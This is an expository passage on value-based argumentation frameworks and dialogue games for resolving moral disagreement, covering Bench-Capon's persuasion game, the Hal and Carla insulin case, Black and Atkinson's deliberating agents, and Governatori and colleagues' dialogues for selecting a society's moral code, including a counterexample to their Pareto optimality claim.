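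If every argument promotes a different value, no argument that has an attacker can be objectively acceptable, meaning acceptable under every ranking of the values, because some audience will rank the attacker's value first. This is a problem for a debate in which the utilitarian, the Kantian and the contractualist each appeal to a different value. They can agree on an attacked argument under all rankings only if some of their arguments promote the same value.

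Facts are an exception. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, on the grounds that preferring a value to a fact is wishful thinking. If it is a fact that the fall would not stop the trolley, that fact defeats U for everyone, and K becomes objectively acceptable.

Checking every ranking is easy with two values, which have only two rankings, but ten values have 3,628,800. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows how to do it in polynomial time. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, so this may not matter much in practice. A more important limitation may be that objective acceptance is all or nothing, whereas *Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines degrees of agreement among audiences.

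### The persuasion game

Bench-Capon, in *Agreeing to Differ* (2002), builds his game on an earlier one that he had devised with Paul Dunne. A defender states an argument, and a challenger tries to show that it is indefensible. The earlier game has three moves:

- COUNTER: either player attacks the opponent's last argument with another argument.
- BACKUP: the challenger, having no attack left on the last argument, returns to an earlier argument of the defender's and attacks it in a different way.
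- RETRACT: the defender abandons a line of defence and starts again from the original claim, but may not rebuild the same set of arguments. (In the game about Paul's car, by contrast, retracting meant giving up the claim itself.)

The defender wins by building a preferred extension that contains the claim. This entitles the defender to hold the claim but gives the challenger no reason to accept it, because another preferred extension may leave it out.

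To turn this into a game of persuasion, Bench-Capon adds a fourth move, VALUE, which only the challenger may play. When one argument attacks another that promotes a different value, the challenger can declare a preference for the attacked argument's value. That attack then fails, as does every other attack from the less preferred value on the more preferred one, and play returns to the attacked argument. The challenger may not contradict earlier declarations and must accept what they jointly imply. For example, a challenger who ranks liberty above life and life above property must also rank liberty above property.

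The defender has no such move because the defender must persuade the challenger, who accepts only arguments that succeed on the challenger's own ranking. But once that ranking is fixed, there is only one preferred extension, so a challenger who cannot defeat the claim has to accept it. The defender may have to use arguments that only the challenger finds convincing. Bench-Capon doesn't regard this as insincere, since the defender still believes the claim on other grounds. For the same reason, a defender who fails to persuade the challenger need not give up the claim.

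Another rule shortens the game by barring both players from returning to an earlier value once a line of attack has moved to a different one. Suppose an argument based on property attacks one based on life, and a player wants to answer with a second argument based on life. This second argument is unnecessary if the challenger ranks life higher, because the attack already fails, and it can't defeat the property argument if the challenger ranks property higher.

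The defender can be sure of winning only if the claim is objectively acceptable, because otherwise the challenger can declare a ranking that defeats it. In the footbridge case, the utilitarian states U, the Kantian counters with K, and the utilitarian replies that U also attacks K. The Kantian then declares that respect ranks above life, and the utilitarian has no moves left. If they swap roles, the utilitarian can defeat the Kantian the same way.

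### Hal and Carla

Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation. Bench-Capon takes the case from the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie and represents it with six arguments.

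| | Argument | Value | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal may use another person's property to save his life | life | B, F |
| B | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | property | C |
| C | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | D |
| D | Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because no one should die of poverty | life | E |
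| E | Poverty is no defence for theft | property | A |
| F | Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | life | C |

Coleman's version contains only A, B and C. Audiences with either ranking accept A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Christie did not want to insist on payment, so he added D, reasoning that if Hal would not have to pay when poor, he should not have to pay when he can afford to. With D added, an audience that ranks life first accepts {A, B, D}, so Hal has no duty to pay, while an audience that ranks property first accepts {A, C, D}, so he must still pay.

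Replying with E doesn't restore the duty to pay, because E defeats D only for an audience that ranks property first, and that audience already accepted C. F is more effective because it attacks A on the basis of A's own value, and no ranking can block such an attack. The available answer to F is C, since Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly.

With all six arguments in play there are seven attacks, and the ranking determines which of them succeed.

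| Attack | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| B on A | fails | succeeds |
| C on B | succeeds | succeeds |
| D on C | succeeds | fails |
| E on D | fails | succeeds |
| A on E | succeeds | fails |
| F on A | succeeds | succeeds |
| C on F | fails | succeeds |

If life ranks above property, nothing defeats D or F, so both are in the preferred extension. D defeats C, which is B's only attacker, so B is in it too. F defeats A, which is E's only attacker, so E is also in it. The extension is therefore {B, D, E, F}.

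If property ranks above life, nothing defeats C or E. C defeats both B and F, which are A's only attackers, so A is accepted. E defeats D. The accepted set is {A, C, E}.

Oddly, the argument for taking property to save a life (A) succeeds only with an audience that ranks property above life, because F attacks A and only C, an argument based on property, can defend A.

E is the only argument in both extensions, and Bench-Capon notes that it is also the one enshrined in law. But the two audiences accept it for different reasons. When property ranks first, A's attack on E fails. When life ranks first, A's attack would succeed, but F has already defeated A. The agreement is also weaker than it seems, because the audience that ranks life first accepts D as well as E, although E attacks D. Bench-Capon's definition allows a set to contain two conflicting arguments if the audience disregards the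 attack between them. It is unclear what someone who accepted both D and E would advise Hal to do if he had no money.

In the persuasion game, suppose the defender claims A, the challenger counters with F, and the defender answers with C. The challenger can't reply with D, because that would return to the value of life after the line of attack had moved to property. So the challenger declares that life ranks above property. This cancels C's attack on F, and the defender has no other answer to F. It would have been a mistake for the challenger to open with B, because ranking life first would then have cancelled B's attack on A, and the challenger would have had to back up and play F.

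So far the challenger has had nothing to lose by ranking life first. This changes if the challenger also has a claim to defend. Suppose the defender holds that Hal may take the insulin (A), and the challenger holds that he may do so only if he pays (C). D attacks C, and the challenger can save C only by ranking property above life. But under that ranking C also defeats F and B, so A stands, and the challenger has to accept A or give up C. The defender likewise has to accept C or give up A, because the only ranking that accepts A also accepts C. Bench-Capon calls this mutual persuasion. He compares it to the familiar tactic of finding out what people value on an uncontroversial question and then showing them what else it commits them to. He only sketched this extended game, but *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) later studied how to find a ranking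 that accepts some chosen arguments and rejects others.

The tactic works only on people whose rankings stay the same across contexts. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) discusses frameworks that record which attacks succeed in each context. A player using such a framework could let property defeat life in one context but not in another, and a concession in the first would imply nothing about the second. Whether this is evasive or sensible probably depends on whether the player can say how the contexts differ.

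Adding a fact can also change the common ground. In the usual telling, Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he takes any. This fact, G, attacks F and defeats it for everyone, because every audience ranks fact highest. The extensions become {A, B, D, G} with life first and {A, C, E, G} with property first. Now A is objectively acceptable and E is not, and a player can accept A without accepting C. If it is uncertain whether Carla has enough insulin, a stubborn challenger can believe whichever answer is more convenient. Bench-Capon therefore recommends settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone about values.

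### Agreeing on an act for different reasons

Players in a deliberation only need to find an act that both accept. In *Agreeing what to do*, Black and Atkinson designed a system in which two software agents can do this without sharing a ranking of values or even knowing each other's.

Each agent starts with its own arguments for and against various acts, with each argument based on one value. The agents take turns to assert an argument, agree to an act, or offer to close the dialogue. An agent uses its own ranking of values to evaluate all the arguments it knows, including those it has heard. An act is agreeable to it if at least one argument for that act survives. An agent agrees to an act if it can. Otherwise it proposes an act it finds agreeable, and failing that it objects to one it doesn't. If it can do none of these, it offers to close the dialogue. The dialogue succeeds when the agents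 agree to the same act in consecutive moves.

In Black and Atkinson's example, two colleagues are choosing a restaurant. The first cares most about a short journey, then about their own enjoyment, then about cost. The second cares most about cost and least about distance, and proposes a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first replies that the Italian restaurant is cheap too, though that isn't why they prefer it. The second can now agree to the Italian restaurant because of its price, and the first agrees because it is nearby.

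The system treats two arguments for the same act as attacking each other if they appeal to different values, because they give different reasons for doing it. The utilitarian and the contractualist disagreed in this way over torture. The agents here can still agree on the act, since each needs only one surviving argument for it.

Black and Atkinson prove that every dialogue ends, that both agents find any agreed act agreeable, and that the agents will agree if some act is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends. But the agents can still miss an agreement that was open to them. In one example, an agent proposes an act by appealing to a value that the other ranks third. The other answers with an objection that convinces them both, and the dialogue ends without agreement. The proposer had another argument for the same act, based on the value the other ranks first, but never used it. *Choosing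 persuasive arguments for action* (2011), by the same pair, therefore lets an agent choose its arguments according to what it thinks the other cares about.

In other cases no choice of arguments would help. In the simplest, each agent has a single argument, the arguments are for different acts, and each agent ranks its own argument's value first. The footbridge case with only U and K has this form. Black and Atkinson suggest that such agents might bargain over their rankings, for example by each swapping its two highest values. Colleagues choosing a restaurant might well do that. But a Kantian who stopped ranking respect for persons first would have changed moral theories, and would presumably want a better reason than the need to reach agreement.

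### How often does exchanging arguments help?

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) tested the system on 1.8 million random cases. They set the number of values and the number of acts each at two, four, six, eight or ten, and used every possible number of arguments from two upwards. They ran 1,000 cases for each combination of these settings. In each case, the program split the arguments equally between the two agents and gave each agent a random ranking of the values.

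For comparison, Black and Bentley used a procedure without any argument, in which the agents just look for an act that both already find agreeable. They scored each result by what the agents would have thought if they had known all the arguments:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | an agreed act that both agents would find agreeable |
| 2 | an agreed act that only one of them would find agreeable |
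| 1 | an agreed act that neither would find agreeable |
| 0 | no agreement |

The procedure without argument failed to reach agreement more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement. Dialogue reached agreement whenever the simpler procedure did, and it scored lower in less than 3% of runs. But when there were only two acts to choose from, as in philosophers' usual version of the footbridge case, the two methods tied more often than dialogue scored higher.

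These results are encouraging, but they compare agents who may speak with agents who may not, which is an easy comparison to win. The scoring also assumes that any agreement is better than none. That is reasonable for colleagues who all want dinner, but in the footbridge case the man dies if the agents agree to push him and lives if they deadlock. Some agreements also depend on the agents not knowing all the arguments. When the agents between them held more than about 80% of the possible arguments (95% with two values), an agreed act was likely to be one that neither would have accepted with full information. Black and Bentley acknowledge that they don't know whether random cases resemble any real ones.

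Murphy, Black and Luck (2016), in *Arguing from similar positions*, closely reproduced these success rates and then varied how many arguments the agents shared at the start, over about 5.5 million dialogues. Agents who shared more arguments agreed less often. With ten values and ten acts, the correlation between overlap and the rate of agreement was −0.96. Agents can change each other's minds only with arguments the other doesn't already have, so if they share all their arguments at the start, they can only agree on an act that both already accepted.

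Professional philosophers are probably close to the first situation. Kantians and utilitarians have been reading each other for a long time, and few of them will hear a new argument about the footbridge. Such a dialogue may be more useful to people new to the question, or on a practical problem where each side knows something the other doesn't. Murphy and colleagues did not test whether agents with similar rankings agree more often, though the similarity of rankings also seems likely to matter.

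### What if one side gives a value no weight?

Bench-Capon's framework assumes that every value has some force for every party. He mentions that an opponent might deny that a value is worth promoting at all, but sets this objection aside to focus on how the values rank. A Kantian may want to raise this objection to summed welfare, on the view that each person's life matters but the total welfare across persons gives no one a further reason to act. The classic utilitarian has the same objection to respect for persons, which in that theory matters only for its effects on welfare. The assumption is a better fit for someone who holds several values and wonders how to rank them than for the Kantian or the utilitarian.

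The most obvious reply is that the Kantian can rank summed welfare last. If the ranking is complete, an argument based on the last-ranked value can't defeat one based on any other value, so the Kantian's verdict on every other argument is the same as if nobody had mentioned welfare. The Hal and Carla example can be used to check this. Someone who gives property no force is left with A, D and F. F defeats A, which leaves D and F, and these are also the life arguments in {B, D, E, F}.

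But an audience can rank a value last and still accept arguments based on it. Suppose that a lifeboat can reach either five swimmers or one, and someone argues for going to the five because this produces the greatest total welfare. If nobody attacks the argument, every audience accepts it, including one that ranks summed welfare last. A Kantian may well agree that the boat should go to the five, but not because this produces the most welfare. Likewise, E was acceptable under both rankings of life and property, but someone who gives property no force doesn't accept it. "Objectively acceptable" therefore means only that an argument is acceptable under every ranking of the listed values.

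Each party could instead have its own list of values. Black and Atkinson's agents start with separate lists, but an agent's ranking must include the value of every argument it hears. The utilitarian can therefore add summed welfare to the Kantian's ranking just by using it in an argument.

The dialogue game that Atkinson and colleagues built on their template has a move that lets a player deny that a value exists. The Kantian can use it to state the objection, but the game cannot resolve it. If the other player won't accept the denial, the dialogue can only end with a record of the source of the disagreement.

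*Choosing the Lens* (2026) instead lets a reasoner switch off a whole perspective. In its main example, an argument fails under every order of priority when all three perspectives count, but succeeds once one of them is switched off. No assignment of values and no ranking can produce the same result. The example depends on the argument sharing a perspective with one of its attackers, so it doesn't contradict the point about last-ranked values. It shows that disregarding a perspective can differ from giving it a low priority.

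*Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) allows an argument to promote more than one value. The argument for sending the lifeboat to the five could then promote both summed welfare and a duty to rescue, and the Kantian could accept it because of the duty. This helps where the two theories already favour the same act. In the footbridge case, the Kantian would still have to decide whether a duty to rescue could justify the push.

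In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon let the players argue about the values and their ranking inside the framework, using arguments that express preferences between other arguments. This comes closest to what moral philosophers do, since neither a Kantian nor a utilitarian considers the ranking a matter of taste, and each would want to argue that the other's is mistaken. But these further arguments may also conflict, and the players may disagree about them for the same reasons as before.

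Finally, the rules could let the challenger strike out a value altogether, just as the challenger may now declare a ranking. This seems the fairest rule to the Kantian, but only factual arguments could then be acceptable to every possible audience, because any argument based on a value would fail with an audience that rejects that value. The agreement that Bench-Capon found across all rankings depends on the assumption that every value counts for something. Two actual players could still agree on more than factual arguments if they share some values or, like the colleagues at the restaurant, have different reasons for the same choice.

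## Can a dialogue select one moral code for a society?

The games described so far end with a verdict on one act, such as pushing a man off a footbridge or taking Carla's insulin. People who live together also need standing rules for cases that have not come up yet. In *Dialogues on Moral Theories*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018) designed a dialogue in which agents propose whole moral codes. In each round a choice function, a rule fixed in advance, picks one of the proposals. They state that under suitable conditions the last code picked is the best of all those proposed. This is true if "best" means the greatest total utility or the highest utility for the worst-off agent, but false for Pareto optimality without a further condition. Deciding on the choice function is harder, because utilitarians and followers of the philosopher John Rawls disagree about which one to use.

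### Codes, utilities and rounds

A moral code is a set of rules with priorities among them. Governatori and colleagues call it a "moral theory", but it is more like a body of law than like utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. Its rules produce arguments roughly as in ASPIC+, and its conclusions are those of the arguments in the grounded extension.

Each code has a utility for every agent and a total utility for the group. These utilities can represent what would happen if everyone conformed to the code, which is how rule utilitarians judge rules. Governatori and colleagues sketch two ways to calculate them. Each agent assigns a value either to every rule that contributes to an accepted argument or to every accepted conclusion, and the agent's utility can be the sum of these values.

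*Modelling Dialogues for Optimal Legislation* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2019) works through an example of the second method. In its code, tax evaders receive severe punishment and the lower class receives subsidies, but a stronger rule denies subsidies to lower-class people who evade taxes. Evasion also makes the country poor. One group consists of tax evaders who count as lower class under the code. For them, the punishment is worth −10, the lack of subsidies −5, the country's poverty −2 and being a tax evader 18, for a total of 1. Removing the rule that denies them subsidies would raise the total to 6, so they have a reason to propose it. These values are stipulated, like the weights in the custody case, and the 18 points from evading tax count as much as anyone else's honest gains.

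The dialogue starts from an arbitrary code. In each round, some of the agents propose codes, and the choice function picks one, which becomes the current code. The dialogue ends when nobody proposes anything. There are four choice functions:

| Choice function | Code it picks |
|---|---|
| Impartial | one drawn at random, with the same chance for each |
| Utility-maximising | one with the greatest total utility |
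| Pareto | one that is Pareto optimal among the proposals |
| Maximin | one whose worst-off agent has the highest utility |

A proposal *S* dominates a code *T* if every agent has at least as much utility under *S* as under *T* and some agent has more. *T* is Pareto optimal among the proposals if no proposal dominates it.

Agents in this dialogue do not have to justify their proposals, and the proposals do not attack one another. Agents use arguments only to work out what a code's rules imply. The dialogue is a deliberation in which the agents cannot try to change each other's minds. It is also a way to search for a good code without checking every possible selection of rules, which Governatori and colleagues reject as inefficient. Even 20 rules allow more than a million selections. They leave the question of how agents should look for good proposals to later work.

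### Three agents and four tax codes

In an example from Governatori and colleagues, agent 1 has a high income from a salary, agent 2 has a high income from evading taxes, and agent 3 has a low income. The current code is T0, and there are three proposals.

| Code | Main provisions | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | the current code | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
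| T1 | slightly higher taxes on the upper classes, subsidies for the lower classes, severe punishment for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| T2 | slightly higher taxes on the upper classes, subsidies for the lower classes, shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| T3 | an amnesty for tax evasion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The utility-maximising function picks T1, and the maximin function picks T2. Governatori and colleagues say that the Pareto function picks T3, but all three proposals are Pareto optimal under their definition, so the function may pick any of them. No proposal dominates another, because T1 is best for agent 3, T3 is best for agents 1 and 2, and T2 is better than T1 for agent 2 and better than T3 for agent 3.

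T3 is the only proposal that makes someone better off than under the current code, T0, and nobody worse off, since agent 1 loses a point under both T1 and T2. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, and Governatori and colleagues may have had this in mind. This has little to do with fairness, since T3 is an amnesty and only the tax evader gains from it.

### Is the last code the best one proposed?

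A choice function selects only from the proposals in the current round, so it might pick a good code in one round and a worse one in the next. To prevent this, Governatori and colleagues require the current code to be among the proposals in every round except the last, which has no proposals. They state that the last code is optimal among all the codes anyone has proposed, by whichever of the three standards the choice function applies.

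If each round picks the code with the greatest total utility, the last code picked has a total at least as great as that of any code proposed. Suppose someone proposes a code *S* in some round. The code picked in that round has a total at least as great as that of *S*. The picked code is also on the list in the next round, so the next code picked has a total at least as great again, and so on until the end. The same proof works for maximin, with the lowest utility in place of the total.

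The claim fails for Pareto optimality. Governatori and colleagues give no proof of it, and they repeat it without one in their 2019 paper. The following two-agent counterexample is our own.

| Round | Current code | Proposals | Code picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (3, 3), (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (4, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Both choices are legitimate. In the first round, no proposal dominates (4, 1), because no other proposal gives the first agent as much as 4. In the second, no proposal dominates (2, 2), because the second agent gets only 1 under (4, 1). If the dialogue ends there, the society gets (2, 2), although (3, 3) was among the proposals a round earlier and is better for both agents.

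The proof for total utility relied on a single number that never falls. Pareto comparisons provide no such number because they leave many pairs of codes unranked. The steps from (3, 3) to (4, 1) and from (4, 1) to (2, 2) are both between unranked codes, but together they lead to a code that is worse for everyone than (3, 3).

One way to repair the claim is to also require that the code picked in each round leave no agent worse off than under the current code. To see that this works, suppose that the last code, *L*, is not Pareto optimal among all the proposals. Then some proposed code *S* dominates *L*, so every agent has at least as much utility under *S* as under *L*, and some agent has more. Let *P* be the code picked in the round when *S* was proposed. No agent's utility has fallen since then, so every agent has at least as much under *L* as under *P*. *S* therefore dominates *P*. This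 contradicts the fact that *P* was Pareto optimal on that round's list, which included *S*.

A code that meets the new requirement is always available if each list is finite. If nothing on the list dominates the current code, the function can pick the current code again. Otherwise, moving repeatedly from a code to one that dominates it eventually leads to a code that nothing on the list dominates. In the counterexample, (4, 1) may still win the first round, but (2, 2) can't replace it, because the first agent would lose 2.

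The repair lets every agent veto any change that would make them worse off. In the tax example, a dialogue that starts from T0 must move to the amnesty if all three proposals are on the list, and it can never move from there to T1 or T2. A dialogue that starts from T1 or T2 stays there, because each alternative is worse for someone. The result then depends on a starting point that Governatori and colleagues call arbitrary. The veto also does not suit the maximin function, because moving from T0 to T2 would require agent 1's permission. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) similarly argues that agents who exchange resources in an egalitarian society need a different test for accepting a deal, because Pareto optimal allocations are typically not the best from an egalitarian point of view.

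Another repair avoids the veto by keeping every earlier proposal on the list. The last choice is then among all the proposals made, so (3, 3) would still be there to rule out (2, 2). This seems to us the better repair for a society that begins with a bad code, though the earlier choices would then matter only as prompts for new proposals.

Governatori and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that a maximin dialogue that raises the lowest utility at some step ends with a greater total than it began with. A move from T1 to T2 is a counterexample, since it raises the lowest utility from 0 to 2 but reduces the total from 8 to 6. The claim is true with "lowest utility" in place of "total", which is probably what they meant.

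### Rawls against Harsanyi

The choice between T1 and T2 is a small version of a dispute between Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society in what he called the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people in this position are behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences but nothing about their own characteristics and circumstances. Someone behind the veil can study the table of tax codes but does not know whether they are the salaried agent, the tax evader or the agent on a low income.

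Harsanyi thought that such a person should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the code with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of T1 is (2 + 0 + 6)/3, or about 2.67, compared with 2.33 for T3 and 2 for T2, so this person chooses T1. When the number of people is fixed, the code with the highest average utility also has the highest total, so this reasoning supports the utility-maximising function.

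Rawls instead defended the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Applied directly to the utilities in the table, this favours T2, where nobody has less than 2. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In the tax example, maximin would still pick T2 even if T1 gave agent 3 a utility of a million, because agent 2 would still have 0 under T1. Greatest total has difficult cases too. It would prefer a code with utilities of 12, 12 and −15 to all the others, because its total is 9.

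Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fair distribution. He calls them "two very different things" and sets out to give reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons succeed, a person could think it foolish to prepare for the worst in everyday life and still think that a society should put its worst-off members first. Harsanyi's cases would then count against the decision rule, though a defender of the standard would still have to explain why a million points for agent 3 should not matter.

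Much of the debate over the argument from the veil concerns whether Rawls can plausibly deny the parties any probabilities about who they are. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that they would reject the difference principle even without such probabilities. Governatori and colleagues avoid this debate by adopting maximin as a choice function without trying to reproduce Rawls's justification of it.

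Maximin also has a separate problem with ties. The lowest utility is 1 under both T0 and T3, so a maximin function choosing between only these two codes may stay with T0, although T3 is better for agent 2 and worse for nobody. *Original Position Arguments* traces this criticism of the difference principle to Amartya Sen and describes a common remedy, which is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third-worst-off, and so on. From lowest to highest, the utilities are 1, 1, 3 under T0 and 1, 3, 3 under T3, so the amended rule selects T3. The rule also ranks every pair of codes and never prefers a dominated one. A dialogue that uses it therefore ends with a code that is Pareto optimal among all the proposals, without giving anyone a veto.

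It is also doubtful that a Rawlsian would choose T2. The agent with 0 under T1 is the tax evader, whom the code punishes severely. Rawls measured advantage by people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity, not by utility. Someone who identifies the least advantaged as those on low incomes may well prefer T1, under which agent 3 does best.

### Is a random draw impartial?

Governatori and colleagues call the first choice function impartial because it gives every proposal the same chance. They connect it with Rawls's idea that moral rules should be those that impartial people would select. But people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance still compare the codes on their merits, even though they don't know who they will be. A random draw ignores those merits, so it could pick T0 when T3 is on the list.

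Treating proposals equally is also different from treating people equally. Suppose that agent 2 submits nine slightly different amnesties and the others submit T1 and T2. The chance of drawing an amnesty is then nine in eleven. The designer could limit each agent to one proposal, but two agents with the same interests would still have twice the influence of a single agent on the other side.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) uses a more common definition of impartiality, under which a measure of welfare must give the same result when people trade places. If agents 1 and 3 exchanged their utilities under T1, the total would still be 8 and the lowest utility would still be 0, so both measures are impartial without a lottery. The random draw makes more sense as a way to break ties, which Governatori and colleagues also suggest. If the Pareto function keeps T1,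 T2 and T3, drawing lots among them at least favours no agent by design.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding up utilities requires one point to mean the same for every agent, and maximin requires a way to tell which agent is worst off. Many economists have doubted that either requirement can be met. An agent's choices may show that the agent prefers T3 to T2, but not whether the agent would gain more from T3 than someone else would lose.

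In the tax example, rescaling or shifting one agent's utilities can change which code is selected, even though every agent still ranks the codes the same way. Multiplying all of agent 2's utilities by 10 changes the totals for T1, T2 and T3 to 8, 24 and 34, so the utility-maximising function switches from T1 to T3, the amnesty. Subtracting 3 from all of agent 3's utilities instead changes the lowest utilities to 0, −1 and −2, so maximin switches from T2 to T1. Only the Pareto function gives the same result after either change, but it already could not choose among the three proposals. Agents who report their own utilities also have an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

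*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* lists other measures from bargaining theory, which start from what each party would get if the talks failed. John Nash's measure multiplies the parties' gains over that fallback. Changing the units of one agent's utility multiplies every product by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But if the fallback in the tax example is T0, no proposal benefits all three agents. T3 is the only one that leaves nobody worse off, but two of its gains are zero, so its product is zero, the same as for T0. An egalitarian measure that the paper also lists applies maximin to the gains instead of to the utilities. The smallest gain is −1 under T1 and T2 and 0 under T3, so this version of maximin ranks T3, the amnesty, highest. Whether an egalitarian supports T2 or T3 therefore depends on whether people are entitled to what they have under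 the current code.

Lawyers and economists often use a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The move from T0 to T1 passes if agents can transfer utility one for one. Agent 3 gains 5 and could give 1 to each of the others, which would leave the agents with 3, 1 and 4. When utility can be transferred one for one, the test approves exactly the changes that raise the total.

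Governatori and colleagues added a Kaldor-Hicks choice function in 2019 but acknowledged that their formalism cannot express compensation. In their definition, a code qualifies if, compared with each Pareto optimal code, it is better for at least one group. Apart from ties, and if a code isn't compared with itself, this is equivalent to Pareto optimality. Compared with any other Pareto optimal code with different utilities, a Pareto optimal code must be better for at least one group, or the other code would dominate it. If a code is not Pareto optimal, some Pareto optimal code dominates it and is at least as good for every group. The new function therefore still can't choose among T1, T2 and T3.

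### Legislatures and private knowledge

The 2019 work sets the dialogue in a parliament, where coalitions replace single agents. Their membership can change during the debate, and they propose adding rules to the existing law or removing rules from it. Governatori and colleagues treat this as the stage before a vote and do not model the vote. They also add two constraints on the choice function.

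One constraint is that a majority of members must have proposed the code. In one example, a single member proposes T1, two propose T2, all five propose T3, and four propose a new code with utilities of 4, 3 and 1. T1, T2 and the new code are all Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone does not select one. A majority proposed only T3 and the new code, so the new code is the only one that meets both requirements.

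The other constraint is to change the law as little as possible. Suppose two coalitions both value the conclusions as the tax evaders do. Removing the rule that denies them subsidies would give each a utility of 6, and removing the punishment as well would give each 16. Removing both rules gives the greatest total utility, but under minimal change only the first would be removed. Minimal change protects the law against sudden revision, even when the law is bad.

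In *Legislative Dialogues with Incomplete Information* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019), each coalition also begins with some rules that the others do not know. The tax evaders hold back a rule that anyone in Italy receives subsidies. When they propose it, it takes priority over the rule that denies them subsidies, because in this model an added rule outranks any existing rule with the opposite conclusion. The code no longer implies that they receive no subsidies, so their utility rises from 1 to 6. Every rule a coalition proposes becomes public, even if the proposal loses.

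This gives the rounds a purpose they lacked in 2018. If all the possible codes were known at the start, one could choose once from the full list. When knowledge is scattered, a coalition can take a rule from someone else's failed proposal and combine it with its own, which may produce a code that nobody could have written in the first round. For simplicity, Governatori and Rotolo use only the utility-maximising function. They say that all the results proved in the earlier papers still hold, but this does not support the Pareto claim, which those papers had not proved.

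### Who chooses the choice function?

In these dialogues, a utilitarian and a Rawlsian cannot argue about whose theory should select the code. Governatori and colleagues define a dialogue as moral if its choice function is moral, and they take the resulting code to be morally justified. The agents may propose any code, but they have no move that challenges the choice function. If that function is maximin, the dialogue applies the Rawlsian's standard from the start.

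Software with maximin built in raises the same problem. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents with a module that applies maximin to the effects of their behaviour on others. It justifies this partly on the grounds that norms chosen to maximise the sum of payoffs may be unfair to some agents. The designers make this moral argument against utilitarianism, while the agents only act on its conclusion.

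An earlier dialogue could select the choice function, but it would need a choice function too. If the functions are ranked by the codes they pick, greatest total ranks itself first because T1 has the greatest total, and maximin ranks itself first because T2 has the highest minimum. Suppose instead that each agent votes for the function that serves them best, and that the Pareto function picks T3, as Governatori and colleagues say. Agents 1 and 2 then outvote agent 3, and the society gets the amnesty. Putting the voters behind a veil of ignorance would prevent this, but they would then have to settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi.

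The Kantian is in a worse position than either of them. Governatori and colleagues take from Kant the idea that autonomous agents adopt their own norms, but their choice functions use only utilities. Suppose a society consists of the six people at risk in the footbridge case, and that surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. A code that requires pushing has a total utility of 5, and a code that forbids it has a total of 1. The lowest utility is 0 under both, so maximin ranks them equally, and the version that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person selects the code that requires pushing. Both codes are Pareto optimal, since the man on the bridge does better under one and the five do better under the other. None of the functions takes into account the objection that pushing uses the man merely as a means. One could assign a large negative utility to being used, but this would turn the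 duty into a consequence, as the value template did.

Governatori and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They set aside the view that people discover moral rules as mathematicians discover theorems. They deal only with people who deliberate about which rules to live by, and they do not study how agents would play strategically. They plan to extend the framework to the theory of the ideal observer, according to which a moral judgement is well founded if fully informed agents would accept it.

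The paper does claim that its framework allows different ethical criteria to be compared. In the tax example, agent 1 has a utility of 2 under both T1 and T2, so greatest total and maximin disagree only about whether agent 3's gain of 4 justifies agent 2's loss of 2. Agent 2 loses because T1 punishes tax evasion severely. The utilities do not settle whether that gives agent 2 a good reason to reject T1, because the answer depends on the merits of the complaint itself.

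## Can a dialogue establish what no one could reasonably reject?

Some philosophers think that only an exchange of reasons can show whether a complaint like the tax evader's is a good one. They hold that a moral claim is justified by being able to survive a fair discussion among the people it affects. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Robert Alexy have tried to state the rules of such a discussion. The British philosopher R. M. Hare asked one person to take every side in turn, and Scanlon compares the objections that different people could raise. All of them want to treat people as equals, but Hare and Scanlon disagree about whether many small objections can outweigh a single grave one. Anyone who builds a dialogue game on these ideas has to take a side on that question.

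### The rules of a fair discussion

Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws, and each person can apply this test alone. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that Kant assumed people could imagine their way into everyone else's situation, whereas in a society with many ways of life they have to ask one another. He therefore replaces Kant's test with a discourse principle, (D), which holds that the only valid norms are those that everyone affected could accept in a practical discussion. A second principle, (U), specifies that a norm is valid when everyone affected could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable effects that everyone following it would have on each person's interests and values.

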